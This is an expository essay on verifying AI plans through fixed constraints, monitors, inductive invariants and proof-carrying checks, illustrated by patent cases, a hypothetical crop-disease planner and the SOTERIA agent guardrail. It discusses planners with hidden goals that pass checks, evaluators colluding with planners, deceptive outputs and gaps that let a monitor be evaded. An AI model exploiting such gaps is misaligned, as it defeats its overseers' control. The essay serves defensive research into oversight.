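# Checking AI plans against fixed constraints without understanding how they work

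## What does it mean to check a plan without understanding it?

Checking an AI plan against fixed constraints means testing whether it meets conditions that people set beforehand, such as a spending limit, without working out how the plan would achieve its result. This matters because AI systems may come to know more about a subject than the people who must approve their proposals. Those people could not judge the science, but they might still be able to judge whether a proposal stays within a budget or whether they could undo it afterwards. Patent examiners have long checked machines this way, and their cases illustrate the logic clearly.

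In December 2024 the inventor David Tibbs defended a power module for electric cars before a hearing officer at the UK patent office. A battery drove a motor, the motor turned an alternator, and the alternator charged the battery. Tibbs had built one from off-the-shelf parts. He reported that the motor drew 160 amps and the alternator put out 250, leaving 90 amps to spare. He also confirmed that the device had no power source besides the battery, which was enough to decide the case. In the UK Intellectual Property Office's decision (2025), the officer, Nikki Dowell, reasoned that the total energy of an isolated system stays constant and some of it always turns into heat, so the alternator must deliver less energy than the motor consumes. She predicted that the battery would run down and the device would slow to a stop, and she refused the application.

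Dowell never explained the 250 amps. One possible explanation is that amps measure current, while power also depends on voltage, so a larger current can carry less power. She did not need to settle that, and she had not even seen the model, which Tibbs could not bring. The engineer John Lienhard describes the method in the University of Houston's *Another Kind of Perpetual Motion*. He thinks most inventors of such machines fool themselves by accidentally hiding a creation of energy somewhere in the design, where it is hard to find once one starts tracing the details. He advises ignoring the details and asking where the energy comes from.

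The same approach can also give a numerical limit. Lienhard imagines a solar collector that heats water to 160 degrees, an engine that runs on the hot water, and outside air at 60 degrees to cool it. The designer hopes to get 20 kilowatts of electricity from every 30 kilowatts of heat. By the second law of thermodynamics, no engine can turn more than a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. A checker can calculate this limit without knowing anything about the engine's pistons or working fluid. If Lienhard's figures are in Fahrenheit, the temperatures are about 520 and 620 degrees above absolute zero, so the fraction is about 0.16 and the engine yields less than 5 kilowatts. Lienhard's own figure is under 4.

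### What a failure proves and what a pass leaves open

Conservation of energy is a necessary condition for a working machine, so a design that violates it will not work, and the examiner can stop there. But a design can meet this condition and still fail. *Section 4* of the manual used by UK patent examiners includes the case of a photo-booth camera with a folded light path. The camera did not claim to create energy, so an energy check would not have rejected it. However, it could not narrow the depth of field as the patent claimed, and the hearing officer found that it could not work as described.

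Checking a design against a law is a much stronger test than inspecting it for flaws. In *perpetual motion machines*, an article on a physics forum, Anorlunda concedes that perhaps nobody can find the flaw in a given machine, but says the machine will still fail. Reviewers also make mistakes. Inventors Digest's *In Search of Perpetual Motion* recounts that in 2006 the US patent office issued a patent on a motor and alternator that supposedly keep generating power after the user disconnects the battery. This invention is similar to Tibbs's device. Approval therefore doesn't guarantee that the reviewer applied the condition correctly, or that a design that meets the condition is any good.

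Even a sound law like conservation of energy is a reliable check only if the examiner counts every energy source. Lienhard's example is the toy bird that repeatedly dips its beak into a glass of water. It looks like perpetual motion, but warm air evaporates the water the bird picks up, which unbalances it for the next dip. An examiner who ignored the air would reject a toy that works. Joseph Newman, an American inventor, instead added a source to defend his generator, which supposedly put out more energy than anyone fed into it. When examiners objected, he answered that it released latent energy from its own materials. With that claimed source included, the output no longer exceeded the total supply.

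The appeal board of the European Patent Office (1988) refused Newman's application on another ground, that he had not disclosed how to build the machine. To show this, the board had to examine the mechanism. In one version of his account, the machine had to reverse the current before it had crossed the coil. At the rotor speed he gave, this would take at least 10,000 kilometres of wire, and the wire in his coils was several orders of magnitude shorter. In the United States, a judge simply ordered a test. According to the New Zealand patent office, IPONZ, the National Bureau of Standards measured the machine and found that it put out no more power than it took in.

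Sometimes a checker can see both that a plan breaks a physical law and what is wrong with its mechanism. In a UK Intellectual Property Office case (2024), an inventor proposed an engine that ran on nitrogen in a closed loop. The officer cited the second law of thermodynamics and also identified the missing part, a means of cooling the gas. The second law was enough to justify the refusal, but identifying the missing part told the inventor what to work on.

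### The same check on an AI plan

Suppose an AI system proposes a programme to eliminate a crop disease in one region. An agricultural agency has to approve it. The agency's biologists can read every step (release this organism here, treat that field in May) and cannot work out why the steps would end the disease. The agency decides to judge the proposal by four constraints:

- The programme stays within a fixed budget.
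- The agency can reverse it.
- It creates no new agents, such as further AI systems that act on the proposer's behalf.
- Its effects stay inside the region.

The *plan* is the proposal, written out before anyone acts on it. The AI system is the *planner* and the agency is the *reviewer*, though a reviewer can also be a single person or a program. The *mechanism*, which the biologists cannot follow, is the causal account of how the steps bring about the result. A *necessary condition* is one that every acceptable plan meets, so the reviewer should reject a plan that fails it, but a plan that meets it may still be bad. An *invariant* is a condition that must hold at every moment while people or machines carry out the plan. If the budget is an invariant, a programme that overspends in spring breaks it, even if it recovers the money in autumn. The planner may also have a *hidden goal*, an aim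 that the reviewer does not know about and would not endorse, such as having the programme leave behind a network of laboratories that the planner can use later.

The analogy with perpetual motion is imperfect because the agency chose its budget, whereas conservation of energy is a fact about every machine. A machine that breaks the conservation law cannot work, but a plan that exceeds the budget might work very well and save the harvest. When the agency rejects such a plan, it is applying its own decision about what to accept, and if that decision was poor, it will throw away good plans.

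Patent examiners can reject perpetual motion machines bluntly because the physical law these machines would break is about as certain as anything in science. Under *Section 4*, where there is substantial doubt about a question of fact, examiners let an application proceed if credible evidence gives the applicant's theory a reasonable prospect of proving valid at trial. A claim to perpetual motion raises no such doubt, but few constraints on a plan are as certain as the law it would break.

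The two constraints also differ in enforcement. No machine can violate conservation of energy, whether or not an examiner checks it, but the crop programme can exceed its budget unless somebody arranges to prevent that.

### Evidence and enforced limits

A reviewer can use a constraint in two ways, which fail differently. The first is as evidence. The agency adds up the costs in the written plan and compares the total with the budget. A total over the budget counts against the plan, and it may also reveal something about the planner, which either misread the instruction or ignored it if it knew the limit. A total under the budget is weaker evidence. A planner with a hidden goal that knows about the check will want to write a plan that passes, as an honest planner will, so a pass does little to distinguish them. The check also assumes that the written plan accurately describes what will happen,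 because the agency is reading a description, as the European board was when it read Newman's.

The other use is as an enforced limit. The agency puts the approved sum into one account and gives the programme no access to any other money. This caps what the programme can spend from that account, whatever the plan contains or the planner wants. Unlike the first use, it works even if the plan is dishonest. But it limits only spending, so a planner that wants the laboratories and can get them for less than the budget will still get them, and nothing in the account will look wrong.

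Much confusion about constraint checks comes from treating checking a plan and enforcing a limit as if they had the same strengths. Finding that a plan is under budget does not limit what the planner can spend, whereas capping the account does. The cap reveals nothing about the planner's motives, though that may matter less if it is tight enough. A budget can be both checked and enforced, but it is much less clear what enforcing reversibility would mean, because it has no equivalent of an account that can run out.

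### Where the checks sit: the open agency model

Either use requires a point at which the reviewer can intervene, and a single AI system that plans privately and then acts on its own plan offers few such points. Eric Drexler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, calls such a system a unitary agent and proposes an alternative, the "open agency", which divides the work into roles. Generative models receive a goal as a prompt and produce many different plans, most of which people discard. Independent evaluators compare the plans and help people select one. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in increments, under budgets and time limits, while independent monitors watch the results and guide revisions. Drexler has in mind large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, which human organisations already divide up this way.

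The agency would use the crop programme's constraints at several stages. It can write the budget into the prompt so that planners aim for it from the start. The evaluators then test each candidate plan against all four constraints and use the results as evidence when selecting one. During execution, the agency can enforce the limits. For example, it might fund one district for one season and release the next payment only after the monitors have looked at the fields. Working in increments also reduces the harm from selecting a bad plan, provided mistakes in the first district don't affect the others.

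The structure is weak where it assumes that the evaluator is independent. Drexler stresses that he is describing roles, and that large, arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of them. If the evaluator is an advanced AI system, the agency has to trust it as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that sufficiently intelligent systems could strike bargains with each other at human expense, such as a checker approving a harmful design in return for a share of the gains. Fixed constraints help a little because checking them can take little intelligence. An accountant or a simple program can add up invoices, for example, and neither is likely to be part of such a bargain.

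Drexler also writes that plans in an open agency must be interpretable as actions by the agents who carry them out, that humans may, with caveats, be able to interpret them too, and that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection." Applied strictly, that last standard would rule out the crop programme from the start. But a plan can seem poorly explained either because the planner left things out or because its full explanation uses biology that nobody at the agency has learned yet. Little is lost by rejecting the first kind, but rejecting the second gives up much of the reason for consulting a planner that knows more than its reviewers. Constraint checks are an attempt to keep some plans of the second kind under consideration. They require only that the steps be interpretable as actions, which is the first part of Drexler's standard.

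### Yudkowsky's objection

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that no output of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) is both "humanly checkable" and powerful enough to safely save the world, by which he means preventing anyone else from building a destructive AGI. He considers an AGI that is smarter than people in the domain where they use it. Such a system searches options that people would not think of, and its outputs take effect through the real world, which nobody fully understands. A plan that people could not have made themselves must also rest on facts they do not know, so they are not competent to work out all its results. In his example, someone in the thirteenth century who is shown the correct design for an air conditioner still does not understand why the air comes out cold.

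The crop programme is a far smaller matter than saving the world, but most of the argument still applies to it. The argument rules out checking whether a plan's consequences will be good. The agency's constraints are less demanding than that, and the argument applies to some of them more than others. The thirteenth-century reviewer could confirm that the air conditioner cost no more than the agreed price. Asked whether its effects would stay inside the room, the reviewer would probably have said yes. For a machine filled with the chlorofluorocarbons that later damaged the ozone layer, that answer would have been badly wrong, and the reviewer would have needed to understand the chemistry to get it right.

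Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Safe plan identification and verification*, last updated in 2016, sets out what a solution would have to achieve for a "Task AGI", a system that people direct at particular tasks. Its users must convey enough, through training cases, answers and instructions, for the system to recognise outcomes in which it has fulfilled the task and find an acceptable plan for reaching one without bad side effects. The users must also be able to verify, by asking further questions, that the plan is acceptable.

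The two texts are in tension over the last requirement. Questions help only if the user can rely on the answers, and *AGI Ruin* warns that a strategically aware system can choose its visible outputs in order to deceive. The agency can check the crop programme's budget without taking the planner's word, by asking for quotations and bank statements. But judging whether the released organism will stay inside the region requires a forecast about biology that the agency does not understand, and the planner is best placed to make that forecast.

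## Which properties can be checked in principle?

The agency struggles to check the crop programme partly because it doesn't know enough biology. But the conditions it must check also differ in logical form, and some forms are harder to check than others, however much the checker knows. Computer scientists worked this out for programs, and their results carry over to plans because both prescribe steps that leave a record. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of actions and results in one execution. For the crop programme, a trace might begin with a payment to a laboratory, a release in one field, and a count of diseased plants in June.

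### Safety and liveness

A *safety property* forbids some bad thing from happening during a trace, and a *liveness property* requires some good thing to happen eventually. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) credits Leslie Lamport with the first informal definitions of both, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider with the proof that every condition on single traces combines one safety property with one liveness property. "Safety" is a technical term here, so overspending counts as a bad thing if the agency decides it does, even if it hurts nobody.

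If a trace violates a safety property, some finite opening part of the trace already violates it, and no continuation can repair the violation. For example, "The programme never spends more than £100,000" is a safety property, because once the total reaches £101,000 the trace has failed.

Owicki and Lamport, in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, describe liveness properties as asserting that execution eventually reaches some desirable state. There is no date by which such a property can be observed to have failed. For example, if a plan must satisfy "the disease eventually disappears", thirty years of failure would not refute the property, since the disease might disappear in the thirty-first.

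A promise that a disease will eventually be gone becomes a safety property once it has a deadline. If the planner promises that the disease will be gone within three years, the record at the end of the third year will show whether it is. An agency can make many vague promises checkable by requiring dates, although checking at the deadline only detects a failure and doesn't prevent it.

### What a monitor can enforce

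A *monitor* is a program that examines each proposed action and blocks those that would break a rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out what such a program can enforce if it observes a single execution and can halt it. The monitor can use only the steps taken so far and the step about to happen, not later steps or what the system would have done in other circumstances.

A rule must meet three requirements for this kind of monitor to enforce it exactly. Whether an execution satisfies the rule must depend on that execution alone, because the monitor observes only one. If the rule forbids some opening part of an execution, it must also forbid every continuation, because the system might stop at that point without correcting the violation. And any violation must show up after a finite time. Together these requirements describe a safety property, so this kind of monitor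 can't exactly enforce any other kind of rule.

A spending limit meets all three. The monitor stores the total spent so far, adds each proposed payment to it, and halts the programme if the new total would exceed the limit. It needs no information about what each payment is for.

Not every safety property is enforceable. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor cannot enforce this rule, because halting the system doesn't stop the clock. It could enforce a limit counted in the system's own steps. The three-year deadline is unenforceable too, because the disease would still be there if the agency halted the programme in year three. Basin and his co-authors (2012) refined Schneider's account by separating actions that a monitor can block from actions that it can only observe. A monitor can only observe a supplier's late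 fee, so to protect the budget it has to block some earlier orders and hold money in reserve.

A simple monitor also cannot make a system take a required action, because it can only stop the system. Schneider describes a rule for online sales under which a seller who has taken a customer's money may do nothing except provide the service. The seller can comply by doing nothing. Later researchers showed that monitors that can insert or suppress actions can enforce somewhat more than safety properties.

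Even when a rule has the right form, someone has to define which actions it covers. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages after reading a file is hard to apply because a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden. The rule works only if its definition of "send" covers them all. For the crop programme, the definition of "spend" would have to cover credit and barter as well as bank transfers. The system must also be unable to alter the monitor.

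### Possible futures and other executions

The agency's second constraint was that it can reverse the programme. Suppose this means that a way back must exist at every stage. Consider two versions of the programme, only one of which keeps a store of the original seed. If nobody uses the store, both versions can leave the same trace of releases and payments, even though the agency could return to the old crop only in the version with the store. A monitor that reads only the trace cannot distinguish the two.

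Lamport (1998), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, calls a property "always possibly" if, at every point in every execution, some continuation leads to the desired state. Linear-time temporal logic, a formal language for describing single executions, cannot express this. But one can still prove it for a particular system by showing how to reach the desired state from every point.

Lamport's example is a system with two numbers, x and y, which both start at zero. At each step the system changes x by one or, if x is zero, changes y by one. From any state, y can still reach 17, because the system could bring x back to zero and then move y towards 17. The system may never do this, but the proof only has to show that it always could. For the crop programme, the corresponding proof would be a recovery procedure that works from every state the programme can reach. Showing that the procedure works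 in a real field takes knowledge of the field. A monitor can directly enforce only a substitute, such as "never destroy the seed store".

The monitor can't detect information leaks either, but for a different reason. Suppose the agency publishes its treatment timetable and promises farmers that the timetable won't reveal which farms have the disease. The timetable puts one farm first, in May. Whether that reveals anything depends on where the farm would have been placed if it had been healthy, which a record of what happened doesn't show. Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on the whole set of a system's possible traces a *hyperproperty*. Their main example is noninterference, which requires that commands from users with high security clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. A limit on the average response time across all executions is also a hyperproperty, since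 one slow execution may be acceptable if the rest are fast.

When a reviewer tightens a plan by removing some of a system's possible behaviours, the change can never break a safety property, but it can break a hyperproperty by creating a leak. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, with no fixed rule for choosing. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. Restricting the system to always output the secret bit adds no new behaviour, but the system then reveals the secret every time.

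A monitor that sees only one trace cannot check these conditions, but it can again enforce a stricter substitute, such as Schneider's ban on sending anything after reading a file. This stops leaks from the file but also blocks harmless messages. Some of the conditions themselves can be checked by analysing the whole system. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys a decade of formal languages for stating hyperproperties and algorithms for checking them.

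### Proving that a limit always holds

A monitor enforces the budget while the programme runs. The agency could instead prove in advance that no permitted sequence of steps will exceed the budget. The standard proof shows that spending is within the budget at the start and that each permitted step keeps it there, so it always stays within the budget.

Suppose the limit is 100, in thousands of pounds. Let *paid* be the money that has already left the account and *owed* be the money committed to orders but not yet paid. Both start at zero, all amounts are positive, and the programme may take three kinds of step:

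- **Order:** add an amount to *owed*, provided that *paid* + *owed* + the new amount is at most 100.
- **Pay:** move an amount from *owed* to *paid*, up to the whole of *owed*.
- **Cancel:** subtract an amount from *owed*, again up to the whole of it.

The agency wants to prove that *paid* never exceeds 100, but the obvious proof fails in its second part. When *paid* is 90 and *owed* is 20, the condition "*paid* is at most 100" holds, but a permitted payment of 20 would take *paid* to 110. Although the programme can never reach a state with 90 paid and 20 owed, because the rule on orders would have stopped it earlier, the condition alone doesn't exclude that state.

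The remedy is to prove the stronger condition that *paid* + *owed* is at most 100 and *owed* is never negative. This holds at the start, when both are zero. An order preserves it because of the proviso. A payment moves money from *owed* to *paid* and leaves the sum unchanged, and a cancellation reduces the sum. Since *owed* is never negative, *paid* cannot exceed 100. A condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves is called an *inductive invariant*.

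A suitable stronger condition always exists in principle. In the appendix to his 1998 paper, Lamport uses the condition that the permitted steps can reach the current state from the start. This condition is true at the start, every step preserves it, and it implies anything that holds in all reachable states. In practice, the hard part is finding a version short enough to write down and check.

The budget proof does not refer to the organism or the disease. It covers every sequence of orders, payments and cancellations, of any length and for any purpose, so a planner with a hidden goal could exceed the budget only by using a type of step that the agency forgot to list, such as an overdraft.

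*Validating Generalized Plans in the Presence of Incomplete Information* (Winslett, 1987) compares two ways to add a constraint to a plan, one of which is the proviso on orders. In its example, an agent named Robbie has a plan for getting to the airport and wants to know whether it still works without speeding. Robbie can attach the constraint to every action as an extra precondition, or try to prove that the plan respects it in every world that could arise along the way. Winslett found that the two approaches have very similar computational complexity.

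Checking a property also requires choosing which plans the proof should cover. In *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, Shrinah and Eder (2018) use the example of a microwave oven that goes into an error state if someone starts it with the door open. A checker that considers every sequence of actions will report this error. Shrinah and Eder regard the report as a false alarm if the goal is to heat food, since a planner with that goal would close the door first. Designers who act on such alarms may needlessly block valid behaviour, so Shrinah and Eder check only plans that reach the stated goal without unnecessary steps.

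That is reasonable for an ordinary planning program, but for a planner that may have a hidden goal, it rules out the problem by assumption. The harmful step could well be one that the stated goal doesn't need, such as setting up a laboratory that plays no part in the cure. An agency worried about this has to check every permitted sequence and accept the false alarms.

### Letting the planner supply the proof

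The stronger condition took some thought to find but only a few lines of arithmetic to check. George Necula's *proof-carrying code*, which Schneider describes, uses this difference. The producer of a program sends it with a proof that it obeys the receiver's rule. The receiver checks the proof mechanically before running the program, and rejects the program if the proof fails. In the original version, people had to write the proofs by hand, but a compiler can now generate them for some rules.

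The receiver doesn't have to trust the producer, because a correct checker will reject a false proof from a dishonest planner, and a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it. This appeals to people who want to use AI systems they cannot fully trust. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, proposes to leave the hard search for proofs to AI while keeping the checker small and trusted. As proofs get larger, she notes, trust rests increasingly on the statement being proved and the assumptions behind it, so people must read those carefully. Someone also has to confirm that the proof is about the system in use.

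### Rice's theorem

If plans can contain arbitrary programs, no checker can correctly decide for every plan whether it keeps to the budget. Given any program that spends nothing, we can build a second program that runs the first and, if the first finishes, spends more than the budget allows. The second program breaks the budget exactly when the first one finishes. A checker that was always right could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

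Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, covers properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

The theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs. People can still prove things about particular programs, as with the three-step budget. The theorem also doesn't affect a monitor, which can block the forbidden payment when the program attempts it, without having to predict it.

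The agency can also restrict the language in which it accepts plans. Suppose a plan may list only fields, a maximum number of treatments for each field and a maximum price per treatment. A plan for forty fields, with up to three treatments per field and up to £500 per treatment, can cost at most £60,000, which can be calculated in a spreadsheet. The restriction excludes any plan containing an instruction such as "hire whoever is needed", because the checker cannot calculate a maximum cost for it.

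The agency can instead use a conservative checker, which approves a plan only when it can establish that the plan is within budget. Suppose a plan makes one set of payments totalling £60,000 if the spring is wet and another set totalling £60,000 if it is dry. A checker that adds up every payment in the plan gets £120,000 and rejects the plan, even though only one set can ever be paid. Such a checker never approves an overspending plan, but it also rejects some plans that are within budget.

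### A proof about a model

The budget proof was about two numbers and three rules. It applies to the agency's bank account only if the account behaves like those numbers. In Lamport's words, "we reason about a mathematical model of a system." In a comment on *Proving Possibility Properties*, he gives the example of a cash machine. A model that made it impossible for the user to press a button would be wrong, so he recommends checking a model by proving that such events can happen in it. This check matters for safety proofs because leaving things out of a model makes them easier. For example, if a model of the crop programme leaves out wind, it may be very easy to prove that the organism never blows out of the region.

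*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to powerful AI systems using three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't. The AI system can remain uninterpretable because the guarantee comes from these three components. This is the approach the agency needs, provided it can get a world model it trusts.

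Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would give. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. The researchers concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, since whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells.

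The main objection, which Dalrymple and colleagues raise themselves, is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee correspondingly weaker. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a guarantee covering n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If the crop model has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong each day, this lower bound is about 84% over a 180-day season and about 33% over three years.

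They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans, then accurate models are possible. That seems right, but people might still be unable to audit those models. If the agency's biologists cannot follow why the crop programme works, they may be no better at auditing the planner's model of the same biology, and then the problem has only moved from the plan to the model. Their third answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model those assumptions are at least written down. This is a good reason to prefer explicit models, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are true.

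The agency's best hope is probably a cruder model that errs on the side of caution. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and intelligibly. The model would allow a set of things that people might do, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe for each of them. A crop model could similarly assume that the organism travels as far each day as the strongest recorded wind could carry it. This approach would not require understanding how the organism cures the disease, but it would still require good evidence that the organism cannot travel further or survive longer than the model allows.

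The specification can also be wrong. A condition such as "stays inside the region" must be translated into a formal statement before a verifier can use it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) identifies this translation as the bottleneck in checking the plans of AI agents built on language models. On a single benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a standard planning language had the right meaning. If a condition is mistranslated, even a correct proof would give the agency false confidence.

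### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was meant to be the largest test of these ideas. The programme, originally directed by Dalrymple, aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

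ARIA has since cancelled the programme's machine-learning work and moved the £18 million set aside for it to tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably develop many of the needed capabilities anyway. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027. The current call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page opened on 4 September 2026, with a first cut-off of 31 October. It funds teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will then attack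 the software.

Cybersecurity suits the method because much of what the proofs must describe is software, which people can inspect. Ammann notes that in an earlier American defence programme, formally verified components on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attack by testers. ARIA said it made the change because of the pace and availability of AI, and did not report that modelling the physical world had failed. But the cancelled call would have been a closer test of something like the crop programme. Ammann still hopes to reach ecology and epidemiology later, but she expects that where causes are this uncertain, the aim may have to shift from proving models correct to checking that they are consistent.

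## How are constraints enforced on AI agents today?

Researchers have built working checkers for AI agents that book flights, handle returns and edit files, though checking plans for an ecosystem is still only a hope. These agents are language models that act through *tool calls*. The model writes a request such as "cancel reservation RES123", and ordinary software carries it out. Every action passes through that software, so a developer can put a check there. The log of calls also provides a trace to check.

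Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026. Fifteen check the agent before it acts, eight check it while it is working, and six check the record afterwards, mostly with a language model as the judge. An early check can stop a bad plan before the agent does anything irreversible. For example, the program AgentProof checked 18 agent workflows and found that 55% failed a policy requiring human approval. But an early check needs the whole plan in advance, and most agents decide what to do as they go. A monitor that runs while the agent is working can handle those agents, because it checks one action at a time.

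### Turning a written policy into rules

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe a system of that name that checks the plan first and then checks each call as well. One of their tests simulates an airline's customer service desk. The airline's policy requires the agent to confirm, before cancelling a reservation, that the customer has not already taken any of its flights. As a formal rule, this becomes:

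∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

In words, every call c that cancels a reservation must come after a call c′ that checked the flown status of the same reservation and returned "true". Without the same-reservation condition, an agent could check one reservation and cancel another. Rules can also track where a value came from. For instance, a refund amount must depend on an earlier lookup of the reservation, which prevents the agent from inventing a figure.

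Each tool has a *contract*, with a precondition on what the agent may send to it and a postcondition on what it will return. For example, a payment tool's precondition might be that the amount is positive, and its postcondition that it returns a confirmation number.

A language model drafts the rules and contracts from the policy documents. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the drafts and write any missing rules. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks and produced 24 rules for the airline, 33 for an online shop and 41 for a collection of office and programming tasks.

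The human review matters because of the translation bottleneck that Dantas and colleagues identified. For temporal logic, they report that translations were correct between 44.4% and 86.11% of the time, depending on how the tool resolved ambiguities. The review did not catch every mistake in SOTERIA. While auditing their results, He and colleagues corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones. An organisation using the system for the first time would have to find such mistakes through its own tests or in live use.

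### Checking every path through a plan

Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel reservation RES123. The planner, a language model, must write its plan in a restricted language, as a set of states connected by transitions. Each transition makes at most one call, and conditions called *guards* determine which transition the agent may take. The language allows no loops, so a verifier can follow every path to its end.

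In the example that He and colleagues use, the planner proposes these steps:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Work out how many hours ago the customer booked it.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, refuse.

The plan follows another clause of the policy, which allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, but it omits the flown-status check. Dafny, a program that proves statements about code, detects the omission before the agent makes any call. It follows each path through the plan, tracking what must be true at each point and which calls the path has made. The path that cancels ends with one cancellation and no flown-status check on record. The rule requires a check before every cancellation, so the proof fails. SOTERIA rejects the plan and reports the broken rule to the planner, which tries again, up to eight times.

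The verifier also checks that every call meets its tool's precondition and that the agent cannot get stuck. In the airline plan, the guards "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours" cover every case. If the second guard were "more than 48 hours", the agent would have no permitted step for a booking made 30 hours ago, and the verifier would reject the plan.

SOTERIA keeps plans short with a library of standard procedures, such as cancellation, that it has already verified. The planner can use each one as if it were a single tool. On the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

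### Blocking calls while the agent works

If no plan passes within the allowed attempts, SOTERIA continues with the best partly verified one. A monitor makes this less risky. Before each call, it adds the proposed call to the trace and tests whether the longer trace would break a rule. An agent that tries to cancel RES123 before running the flown-status check receives a message to run the check first. The agent can then consult the plan, which SOTERIA presents as a flowchart of the remaining steps.

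In the usual mode, the agent may depart from the plan as long as it breaks no rule. For example, it could look up a second reservation for the customer. A stricter mode blocks every call that the plan does not allow at that point.

He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks to measure what each contributes. Success here means completing the task without breaking any rule.

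| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verification added | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Standard procedures added | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| Monitor added | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plan prevented few violations. Some plans were only partly verified, and the agent carrying out a plan is a language model that may not follow it. The plan check supplied evidence, but only the monitor enforced the rules.

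### Results and costs

The full evaluation covered 207 tasks on three benchmarks with four language models. SOTERIA broke none of the formal rules. It was compared with an agent with no guardrail and agents using one of three existing guardrail systems. None of these alternatives completed more than 93% of tasks without a violation on any benchmark. For each combination of model and benchmark, SOTERIA's success rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative's.

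SOTERIA's monitor enforces the same rules that He and colleagues use to count violations, which makes its perfect conformance score less surprising. For rules about what must happen before a call, zero violations mainly shows that the monitor works. Rules about what must happen after a call are harder to enforce. For example, one rule requires an agent that has written a file to read it back, and a monitor that only blocks calls cannot make the agent do that. SOTERIA therefore verifies that the plan includes the later step and checks again when the task ends.

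The gains in success are more informative, and many of them came from telling the agent what to do next. In one shop task, Claude Opus 4.6 without a guardrail made eleven calls to look up a customer, an order and a product, then passed the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. With SOTERIA, the same model completed the exchange. Its success rate on the shop benchmark was 90.4%, compared with 46.5% for the best alternative.

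He et al. conclude that safety and usefulness "need not be traded off". Their figures support this for the airline and the shop, where SOTERIA completed at least as many tasks as any alternative, even counting tasks in which a rule was broken. But on Toolathlon, the office and programming benchmark, Opus completed 30.2% of tasks with no guardrail and only 18.6% with SOTERIA. SOTERIA still led in tasks completed without a violation, because the unguarded agent broke a rule in more than half of the tasks it completed. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much the rules matter. Some of them, such as listing a folder before writing to it, are ordinary good practice.

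The main results also come from a single attempt at each task. He and colleagues separately ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three planning retries to save money. SOTERIA's success rate averaged 50.8%, against 48.0% for AgentSpec, an existing guardrail, and the confidence intervals overlapped. SOTERIA's conformance remained perfect, while AgentSpec's averaged 91.2%. On this evidence, SOTERIA's advantage in conformance is secure, but it may complete only slightly more tasks than AgentSpec when the planner has fewer retries.

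SOTERIA costs more than an unguarded agent in conversations because it makes a new plan each time the customer replies. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost 12.5 cents instead of 3.1. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, SOTERIA often saved money. For example, a task with Opus cost 43 cents instead of 97. The monitor adds almost nothing to the cost because it only searches a log.

### AgentSpec and Agent-C

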